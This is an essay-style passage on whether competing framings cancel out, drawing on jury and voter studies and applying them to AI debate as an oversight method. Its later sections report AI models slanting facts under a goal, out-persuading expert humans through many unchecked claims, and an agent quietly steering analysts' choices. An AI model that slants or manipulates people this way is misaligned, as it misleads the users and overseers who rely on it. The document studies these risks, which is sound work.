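Trials and election campaigns put two slanted cases in front of people who have to choose between them. Researchers have used both to test whether opposing framings cancel each other out, usually by keeping the facts fixed and changing how one or both sides present them. They do cancel out, but mostly when the two sides are about equally persuasive, and the side with the truth isn't always the more persuasive one.

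### Jurors look for a story

Witnesses in a criminal trial give the evidence in pieces and out of sequence, and sometimes nobody saw the most important events. In the 1980s, the American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors reach a verdict from such evidence. According to their *story model*, a juror arranges the evidence into a story of what happened and fills the gaps with likely causes and motives. In this model, the juror then picks the verdict that best matches the story, rather than deciding directly from the original evidence.

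In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) describe what makes a juror accept a story. It should cover most of the evidence and be coherent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself, fits what the juror knows about the world and has no missing parts, such as the motive for a killing. Jurors are more confident in a story if no rival story is also coherent. A false story can have all of these qualities. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, they warn that a consistent and plausible story leads jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of the witnesses and the strength of each inference.

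Interviews with mock jurors supported the model. People who chose different verdicts told different stories, although they understood the law in much the same way. In a memory test, jurors were more likely to recognise sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, and to falsely recognise such sentences when they had never heard them. But they might have chosen a verdict first and made up a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, therefore varied how easy each side's story was to construct, to see whether the verdicts changed too.

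They summarised a real murder trial in 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, which argued self-defence. In *story order*, a side's sentences followed the events as they had happened. In *witness order*, they followed the sequence in which the original witnesses had testified. The 130 students each heard one of four recordings, always with the prosecution first, and chose between murder and not guilty. These percentages chose guilty:

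| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same evidence, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31 to 78 per cent. By the half-difference measure from the payment-page example, the framing shift is ½ × (78% − 31%), or 23.5 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only 32 or 33 students, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

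When the defence also used story order, convictions fell from 78 to 59 per cent, close to the 63 per cent when neither side did. Presenting all the contrary facts in an order that was hard to follow did not prevent the shift towards conviction.

Jurors who heard both sides in story order were also more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and it seems to conflict with their claim that a good rival story lowers confidence. It suggests that two well-told cases could make a judge surer but no more accurate, though the experiment can't show which verdicts were right. *Jury Decision Making*, an overview of the psychological research, calls this the greatest difficulty in assessing juries, because later evidence such as a DNA test rarely establishes whether a verdict was correct.

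The influence of stories may also depend on when people have to decide. In later experiments, jurors who gave a single verdict at the end reasoned from a story, while those who made a judgement after each block of evidence adjusted a running estimate.

### Competing stories in the Simpson trial

Lawyers in a real trial choose their own stories. Hastie and Pennington used the model to explain why a jury in 1995 acquitted the former football player O. J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife and another man. They call their explanation speculative because they worked it out after the verdict and relied on what jurors had told reporters.

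The prosecution committed early to one detailed timeline. The timeline ran from a history of domestic violence to the killings and then to Simpson's return home, where he had about six minutes to wash and change before meeting his driver. Because it was so detailed, the defence could point out many small inconsistencies. The defence offered several partial stories, including that police officers planted blood and that technicians contaminated the samples. Either could explain much of the physical evidence without identifying another killer.

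Facts counted only if they had a place in a juror's story. Several jurors set aside the domestic violence because they saw no link to the murders. Hastie and Pennington also think that the story about planted evidence seemed more plausible to Black jurors than to white ones, because more of them knew of police misconduct from their own or their families' experience. They doubt that this was an unreasonable bias, since nobody knows how common such misconduct is. So the same contest between two stories could end differently in front of a different audience.

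Part of the defence's advantage came from the law, which required it only to raise a reasonable doubt. AI debaters normally have equal burdens of proof, but a debater who defends one specific explanation still gives its opponent more to attack. Recursive debate depends on this to expose false claims, but an honest debater could also lose over a small mistake that doesn't affect the answer.

### Whether opposing lawyers correct a biased judge

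An old argument for adversarial trials is that a second advocate stops the judge from deciding too soon that a case fits a familiar pattern. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested this in an experiment they published with Allan Lind in 1972. Some students first read similar cases that led them to expect a particular verdict. They then judged a new case presented by either one neutral presenter or two opposing ones. Their expectations affected the verdict less when there were two opposing presenters.

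This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that competition can reduce a judge's existing bias. However, it compared competition with a rather weak alternative, because the students listened passively to a single presenter, whereas judges in much of continental Europe question witnesses themselves. The presenter also differs from the single adviser in consultancy, who is partisan.

Competition can also distort the evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lawyers, gathering facts and then presenting them. The experiment varied how far the available evidence favoured one party. When the early facts were bad for the client, partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones, so the evidence presented to the decision maker made the case look more evenly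 balanced than it was. In an AI debate, the debater with the wrong answer has the same incentive to search for every fact that makes its case look plausible.

Human advocates may slant a case without intending to. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of legal conflict, suggests that taking one side changes how people interpret the evidence and moves their own beliefs toward that side.

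Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it helps to speak first or last. Thibaut and Walker concluded that the most recently presented evidence had the greatest influence in court. D. C. Pennington (1982; not the Nancy Pennington of the story model), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that earlier experiments had not reproduced courtroom procedure well enough, kept the structure of a criminal trial, and found that early evidence had the advantage. Because the same position doesn't always help, an overseer is better off running the debate in both orders, as Kovařík and Carey suggested, than correcting for a fixed advantage.

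### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

When a lawyer presents inadmissible evidence, the other side can object and the judge can tell the jury to ignore it. Irving and colleagues' proposal that judges penalise misleading statements also relies on people being able to discount something they have already heard.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors followed the instruction better when the judge explained the ruling. When a lawyer objected to evidence but the judge allowed it, the dispute made the evidence more influential. Similarly, a debater who tries and fails to discredit a slanted claim could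 make the judge pay more attention to it.

Ignoring inadmissible evidence is harder than ignoring loaded wording. Courts often exclude evidence that is true and relevant, such as evidence the police obtained illegally, so a juror who uses it may be trying to reach the right answer. A debate judge has no such reason to be swayed by "collapsed" instead of "stopped". The benefit of giving reasons seems more likely to carry over to debate. An opponent's explanation of why a comparison is misleading should help a judge more than a general warning about slant.

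### Professional judges make intuitive errors too

Legal training offers only partial protection. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) reports that 252 Florida trial judges correctly answered an average of 1.23 out of three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball must cost five cents. The 175 judges who said ten cents estimated, on average, that 91 per cent of their colleagues would get it right, while judges who answered correctly estimated 65 per cent. The judges who got it wrong thought the question was easier, so a judge's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they have made this kind of mistake.

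Guthrie and colleagues also gave judges invented legal cases. In one, a schoolteacher lost an arm after a delivery truck hit his car. Some judges read that his lawyer had asked for "a significant monetary payment" during failed settlement talks, and others read that the lawyer had demanded $10 million. The $10 million figure raised the awards, although it added no information about the injury. Judges who saw it awarded a mean of $2.21 million and a median of $1 million, compared with a mean of $808,000 and a median of $700,000 in the other group.

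In a similar experiment, the defendant asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was worth less than the $75,000 minimum. All but two of the judges who considered this argument rejected it, yet the group's average award was $882,000, compared with $1.249 million from judges who had not considered it. A judge can apparently reject an argument and still be influenced by a number in it. Neither experiment included a competing number from the other side, so we can't tell whether an opponent would have protected the judges from this influence.

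An opponent could probably have helped with another of their problems, in which a barrel falls from a warehouse hoist and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and 90 per cent of those fall, compared with 1 per cent of properly secured barrels. About 40 per cent of the judges put the probability that carelessness was the cause above 75 per cent. But out of a million barrels, 900 would fall through carelessness and 9,990 despite proper care, so the probability is about 8 per cent. A judge can follow that calculation once someone sets it out, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students chose correctly once they saw their gambles added together.

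In one test, judges resisted the common tendency to think an event was predictable after learning that it happened. Guthrie and colleagues asked some judges whether a police officer had good enough grounds for a warrant to search a car. Other judges were told that the officer had searched the car without a warrant and found drugs and a murder weapon, and they had to decide whether to admit that evidence. In the first group, 23.9 per cent accepted the officer's grounds, compared with 27.7 per cent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers had earlier asked judges which outcome of an appeal had been most likely, knowing the actual outcome strongly affected their answers.

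Guthrie and colleagues suspect that the detailed law on searches made the judges stop and reason. They admit that the two problems also differed in that one asked for a legal ruling and the other for a prediction. To encourage such reasoning, they propose more time, written explanations, better training and greater use of scripts, checklists and tests that list the relevant factors. They give the example of a dermatologist who recognises a growth at a glance, then compares its features with a mental checklist before trusting the diagnosis.

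A judge of AI debates could check in the same way whether each side had answered the other's strongest fact. But Guthrie and colleagues did not test a checklist, and the court judges who resisted hindsight bias already knew the rules well. Experience may help little without feedback. Court judges rarely find out whether their decisions were right, and those with more years on the bench did no better on the puzzles.

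### Voters who hear both frames

Early experiments on political framing usually gave each person one frame. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) that voters normally hear from both sides. They asked people about government spending on the poor, mentioning that it could help poor people get ahead, that it could mean higher taxes, or both. A second experiment, about a rally by an extremist group, used free speech and public safety as the opposing frames. Hearing only one frame moved people towards its side, even some whose general values favoured the other. People who heard both frames were more likely to choose the position that matched their values.

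That is a good outcome for a voter deciding how to trade taxes against help for the poor, but it would be a bad one for the shop's manager. The payment page failed for a particular reason, and the debate is useless if two competing frames only return the manager to an earlier opinion. The models of competing interpretations also predicted this.

Competition works best against equivalence frames. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman gave people problems like the one about the epidemic. The usual framing effect shrank or disappeared when they also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with people who had read that wording.

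### A strong frame against a weak one

Dennis Chong and Druckman studied unequal contests in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first had a separate group rate how effective various arguments were. For a proposal to limit urban growth, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour, and higher housing costs were a strong argument against. A weak argument against it was that ordinary voters lacked the knowledge to decide such a complicated question. Other participants then read different combinations of these arguments, sometimes with one side's argument repeated.

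Two strong opposing frames tended to offset each other. When a strong frame faced a weak one, the strong frame won even if participants read the weak one more often. A weak argument could even push people further towards the other side. It is reassuring that repetition isn't enough to win, but this also means an honest debater can't make up for a weak frame by repeating it.

In Chong and Druckman's account, a frame is strong if it brings to mind an idea that people already understand and consider relevant to the issue. The frame doesn't have to be true, so an exaggeration that appeals to a common fear can be stronger than an accurate argument that depends on unfamiliar knowledge. If the shop's manager has suffered from bad updates before, "it broke after an update" is a strong frame whatever the logs contain. A debater with a decisive but obscure log entry has the weaker frame until it explains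 why the entry matters.

Measuring an argument's strength by asking people how effective they find it is close to circular. Because a separate group gives the ratings, the experiment still tests a real prediction, but it doesn't explain why one argument is stronger than another. A developer could use the same method to find out which frames work on a judge, but would need questions with known answers to learn whether those frames favour the truth.

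Timing can give one side an advantage even when the two sides are evenly matched. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. This should be a smaller problem in an AI debate, which lasts minutes or hours and which the judge can reread.

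### What cancels, and for whom

Cancellation in these experiments usually means that the average opinion returns to about where it would have been without the slant. That average can hide many individual changes. Suppose 20 of 100 jurors switch to guilty because the prosecution tells a good story, and 20 others switch to not guilty because the defence does. The share of guilty votes stays the same, even though framing changed 40 votes. A debate has one judge or a few, so errors that balance across a crowd can still decide individual debates.

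Two copies of the same AI model should be more evenly matched than a rich defendant's lawyers and an overworked prosecutor. Both can put their evidence in story order and answer within minutes, so the 59 per cent cell of Pennington and Hastie's table is a better guide to debate than the 78 per cent cell. But equally skilled debaters may still have unequal material, because the true explanation may involve coincidences, gaps or technical details that make a poor story, and the opponent will take advantage of that.

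Jurors and voters are imperfect stand-ins for the judge of an AI debate. Jurors hear most evidence once, often over several days, then deliberate with others under a standard of proof that favours the defendant. Voters often choose between values and have little reason to study the arguments, since one vote rarely changes the result. A debate judge may be able to inspect quoted evidence, ask questions and practise on cases with known answers, all of which should help. But the judge may understand the subject far less well than a juror understands a bar fight, and so may have little to judge by except how good the story is. An AI debater can also learn what persuades a judge from many thousands of that judge's verdicts, while a trial lawyer learns from a limited number of juries.

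## How AI advocates slant facts and how well they persuade

Language models with a reason to favour one side tend to include unfavourable facts but change how they present them. AI models have also persuaded people in conversation more effectively than champion human debaters. In these studies, no AI opponent answered the slanted case, so they measure slant and persuasion without the protection debate is supposed to add.

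### Six facts, with and without a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) compares summaries written from the same facts, much like the two accounts of the payment page. A model receives six facts, without labels, about something a person has to decide on, such as a health plan or a retirement fund. Three facts favour it and three count against it. The model writes one short summary under neutral instructions and another with a role and a goal, such as working for an insurer that wants more families to enrol in the plan. The instructions never call for deception or specify how to achieve the goal.

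The researchers used 160 invented scenarios from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. They tested eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 setups.

Another AI model, Qwen3 8B, scored the summaries. It first matched each sentence to the facts it stated, which showed what the summary had left out. It then compared the sentence with the original fact and scored the wording as +1 if it made the goal look better than a neutral statement would, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it made the goal look worse. For example, one model changed "$8,900", the most a family might have to pay in a year, to "just $8,900", which is still accurate but favours the insurer. Giannouris and colleagues call this the framing score, although it covers only wording. They scored omission, order, the share of text given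 to each side and the loss of numerical detail separately.

The effect of the goal on wording is the average sentence score of the summary written with the goal minus that of the neutral summary. Across the 12 set-ups, the mean effect was 0.202, roughly as if one sentence in five had moved up a step. It ranged from 0.146 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.305 for DeepSeek V4 with reasoning, and was statistically significant in every set-up. The goal also changed the order of the facts. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often with the goal than without it.

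The summaries included almost as many of the unfavourable facts under the goal (98.5 per cent) as under neutral instructions (99.6 per cent), so a checker who looked only for missing facts would have passed nearly all the summaries. Larger models weren't consistently more neutral, and reasoning reduced the distortion in some models and increased it in others. The subject mattered more. The effects were largest in media, workplace and financial scenarios, and most models showed almost none in law. Giannouris and colleagues suggest this is because legal writing has stronger conventions of precision and caution.

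### How far to trust the automatic scores

The researchers checked samples of the scoring by hand. They agreed with the AI scorer on 587 of 600 decisions (97.8 per cent) about matching sentences to facts. For wording, they gave the same score as the AI to 79 of 100 sentences and were within one step on 97. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.881 for matching and 0.685 for wording. The finding about omission is therefore based on a more reliable measurement than the finding about wording.

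Some scoring errors should cancel because the same scorer rated both summaries. A scorer that rated sentences slightly too favourably, for example, would have raised both averages. The direction of the shift is well established, but its exact size is uncertain because it depends on the scorer. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen3 8B, the effect on one model's wording rose from 0.185 to 0.294 and on another's from 0.234 to 0.315.

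Human readers also noticed the difference. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which instructions had produced them. They saw all six facts and chose which summary, if either, gave a more favourable impression than the facts justified. They chose the goal-driven summary in 56 per cent of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14 per cent on the 25 pairs with the lowest. So the scores reflect something readers recognise, though even the most distorted summaries often seemed fair to them. The readers weren't making the decisions, so this test can't show how many people would have chosen a different health plan.

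### Why debaters may omit more

Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had little need to drop any. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested AI agents on data analysis, which involves many more choices. Researchers assigned the agents opposing prior beliefs, then had them analyse data from political science, public health, psychology and biology. Given the same data and question, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. After exploring several analyses, they tended to select a final one that agreed with their assigned belief.

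A debater that has thousands of log entries to draw on and only a few hundred words to argue in is more like those agents than like a model summarising six facts. It has to leave out almost all of the entries, and it can choose which ones to suit its side.

An opponent can repair an omission by supplying the missing fact. Slanted wording or order needs a different reply, such as pointing out that the word "just" before a price adds no information. A correction helps only if the judge uses it. In Pennington and Hastie's mock trial, all the jurors heard every fact, but the order of the evidence still had a large effect on their verdicts.

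Instructions can reduce this kind of slant. When Giannouris and colleagues told two models to keep the goal but not to soften or amplify any fact, the effect on wording fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in one and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. Neither model was competing for a reward, but a debater in training has an incentive to ignore such an instruction whenever slant helps it win, unless the judge penalises it for doing so.

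### AI against champion debaters

Measuring slant in a text doesn't show whether the text changes anyone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

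All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen members of the public could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which proposals to argue and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

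| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion-level debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

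The policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a larger shift isn't evidence of a larger mistake. But the result of a conversation depended heavily on who argued for the proposal, even when the proposal was the same. In a debate between unequal debaters, that dependence would be a reason to distrust the verdict.

### More claims in less time

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI models in the same experiment,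 they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

Limiting the AI's length and speed worked better. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers held some AI models to about the debaters' length and speed. This removed the AI's advantage, but these models still persuaded as well as the coached debaters, who were the best-prepared people in the study (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

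The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between groups, and the experiment changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which suggests that the effect didn't come from extra words alone.

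Accuracy seemed to matter much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted a group's success less well than counting all of them. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* describes how Hackenburg's team had earlier found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

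### Whether volume is content or framing

Length is part of framing, even though supplying more facts looks like better argument. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why extra claims persuade, each leading to a different conclusion.

A longer list of claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little evidence. That effect would come from content, and an ideal judge would respond to it too, provided that the claims were true and new to the judge. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. That effect is partly due to content, but it rewards a debater for searching for the listener's weak points. Finally, people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong without weighing each one, which would be an effect of framing.

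In the payment page example, a debater can quote many true claims that together add little evidence. Suppose the debater blaming the update quotes thirty log entries, each recording that the database refused a connection. One entry is weak evidence that the update is to blame, and it moves the manager from even odds to 52 per cent. The other 29 record the same shortage, so they should leave the manager at about 52. If the manager treats all thirty as independent evidence, the figure rises to about 92 per cent, and that further rise is an effect of framing because it comes from repeating the content.

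The experiments don't show how much of AI's advantage came from each of the three causes. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, so the added persuasion had little to do with whether the claims were true. But this doesn't settle how much each cause contributed, because people who can't check a claim may reasonably give both kinds the same weight.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Hardly anyone can inspect 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour. A debate can give the judge as much time as needed and set the same word limit for both sides, so that neither can outwrite the other. But both sides can still fill their space with more claims than the judge can check, and an opponent may need several sentences to answer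 one misleading claim.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

The people in those conversations were members of the public discussing politics. Specialists might resist better on a question in their own field. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial connected with the Anthropic Fellows Program, the AI company's research programme. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent to judge whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it.

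*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the task's four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For instance, an analyst could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by production. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the agent was instructed to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

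The analysts chose the agent's option on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had ignored it. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent supported it than when the agent opposed it. By the half-difference measure, the average shift was 36 points, compared with 23.5 in Pennington and Hastie's mock trial. The comparison is loose because the agent supplied arguments as well as framing them, and also did much of the work. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

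The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which could be due to chance. The four analytical leans together predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, an adviser can influence a conclusion through the choices that lead to it, even when its opinion on the conclusion has little effect. Recursive debate also reaches a verdict through a series of small choices, so a judge who looks for slant only in the closing argument could miss it.

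Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Guthrie and colleagues proposed written reasons as one safeguard for court judges. This trial suggests that written reasons may repeat an advocate's case while looking like independent thought, so an overseer can't rely on them to show who influenced the verdict.

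Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. An analyst who knows that the agent is usually competent has some reason to trust its advice on a close call. The trial doesn't show whether the agent persuaded people or they just went along with it. It was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

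The arrangement resembles consultancy. According to 凤凰网, the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Debate would supply both cases, but each would come from an advocate trying to win.

### People who don't listen

Persuasion in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary life, where people can ignore the persuader. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds little sign of it in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 per cent replied. Influence operations that used ChatGPT have also struggled to find an audience. None of the five in OpenAI's first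 report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

The election result is weak evidence, because many things influence voters and watching an advertisement made with AI is very different from talking to an AI. The reply rate is more informative, but it doesn't measure whether the conversation changed the minds of those who replied. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source. Simon likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

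Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They say a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They also contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will easily swing elections, but they apply much less to a debate judge, who is more like a participant in the experiments than like a voter. The judge has to read both arguments, so the debaters already have the attention that campaigns struggle to get. The judge also gives a verdict straight away, before the effect can fade, and in training that verdict immediately becomes a reward. Finally, debate is meant for questions on which the judge knows less than the debaters and may have no firm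 opinion to defend.

A judge knows that each debater wants to win, which should discourage the default trust that Tadepalli describes. The judge also hears from an opponent with a reason to check the other side's facts. Participants in the persuasion experiments had no such opponent, and their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An opponent could expose many of those false claims by producing the right figures, but would find it harder to counter 37 true claims chosen because they all supported the other side.

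## An experiment that slanted one side of an AI debate

Liu and colleagues generated debates in which two AI debaters accused different suspects of the same misdeed. They slanted one debater's case and asked 369 people to pick the guilty suspect. The slant moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

This is the most direct test so far of whether framing can sway the judge of an AI debate. But the opponent's text stayed the same whether or not the other side slanted its case, so the experiment can't show how much a real reply would have helped.

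### Four mysteries with known culprits

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) is a collection of 191 short detective stories from a puzzle website, used to test how well language models reason. Most of the stories have four or five suspects and one culprit. On average, 47 per cent of the website's readers choose correctly on their first attempt, while random guessing would be right 24 per cent of the time.

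Liu and colleagues picked four stories that didn't involve serious crime. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears because his mother has locked him in at home. In the other three, thieves steal a diamond necklace from a dinner party, a briefcase from a train and a trophy from a school.

One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the website's readers had found most suspicious. Both debaters worked from the same story and had instructions not to invent facts. The judges never saw the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them. A judge who guessed between the two suspects would be right half the time.

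### Six scripted turns

The two debaters alternated, speaking three times each. They described what had happened in turns 1 and 2, made their accusations in turns 3 and 4, and attacked each other's accusation in turns 5 and 6. The opening descriptions already included facts chosen to help the speaker's side, so even the "unslanted" debates contained some slant on both sides. The experiment measured the effect of adding more slant to one side.

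For the content plan, an AI model picked two reasons to think each suspect guilty and two to think each innocent, along with the sentences from the story that supported them. In the necklace story, one reason to suspect the culprit was that her pointed heels could have left the marks in the bedroom carpet, and one reason to suspect the other suspect was that his baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. The content plan arranged this material almost sentence by sentence, so the style plan covered only how to express it.

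To slant a debate, the researchers regenerated one debater's accusation and rebuttal and left the other four turns alone. They used four kinds of slant, applied each to either side, and made two versions every time:

4 stories × (1 unslanted + 4 kinds × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

The researchers recruited 400 people online, from 35 countries, and showed each of them one debate. Judges did a practice round first and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The researchers dropped 31 people, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words a minute. Their preregistered plan included a rule for excluding people who failed an attention check, but none for reading speed.

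### Where the 8.6 points come from

| Debates | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side slanted | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker slanted | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker slanted | 149 | 49.7% |

The half-difference measure gives the framing shift:

shift = ½ × (66.9% − 49.7%) = 8.6 percentage points

If judges would otherwise split evenly between two suspects, a shift of this size means that a side wins 58.6 per cent of verdicts when it slants and 41.4 per cent when its opponent does. If slant had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance about twice in a thousand experiments. The shift is well below the 23.5 points in Pennington and Hastie's mock trial.

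Slant may have helped the second speaker more than the first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges chose the slanted side 66.9 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50.3 per cent when it spoke second. The higher figure for the first speaker doesn't show that slant helped it more, because judges of the unslanted debates chose the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time and the second 29.2 per cent. Compared with those debates, the second speaker's share was 21.1 points higher with slant, and the first speaker's was 3.9 points lower. Only 72 people judged the unslanted debates, though, so this difference in slant's effect could be partly chance. The 8.6-point estimate doesn't depend on the unslanted debates, because it compares the two slanted groups with each other.

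### Which kinds of slant worked

| Kind of slant | What changed | Judges | Shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The debater added a second supporting reason | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | The debater kept returning to one early point | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | The debater described ordinary facts in technical or legal language | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
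| Overlooked fallacies | The debater used faulty reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four estimates favour the slanted side, but every interval includes zero. The study had enough judges to detect an average effect, but not enough to show that any one kind works or that some work better than others.

Some kinds of slant changed the content too. In the length debates, the longer case included an extra reason, so a judge who found it stronger may have been responding sensibly. The other three shifts average about 7.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval of about 1.5 to 14. So the overall result probably doesn't depend on the extra reasons.

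Fallacies change an argument's inferences, which are also part of its content, so a judge who accepts one has made a mistake in reasoning and not just reacted to wording. Anchoring changed where and how often a point came up. Jargon comes closest to testing wording alone, but the 7.2-point shift it produced on its own could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that a mixture of advocates' tactics can sway judges, but much weaker evidence that wording alone can.

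### An opponent who never answered the slant

Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the other side can respond. Their debates included rebuttals, but each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opposing argument, not the words the judge read. So a debater couldn't object that its opponent's forensic language added nothing to an ordinary fact, or point out a third possibility when its opponent presented a false choice.

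Keeping the opponent's text fixed was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the slant, but it prevented the opponent from replying to the slanted text, which is how debate is supposed to correct slant. A reply might have reduced the 8.6-point effect, most easily in the debates with fallacies, where the opponent could have explained the error. Or it might have made the slant more influential by drawing attention to it, as failed objections did for inadmissible evidence in the jury studies. An experiment could measure the difference by showing some judges the fixed rebuttal and others a rebuttal written in answer to the slanted text.

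### Debates chosen because they moved an AI judge

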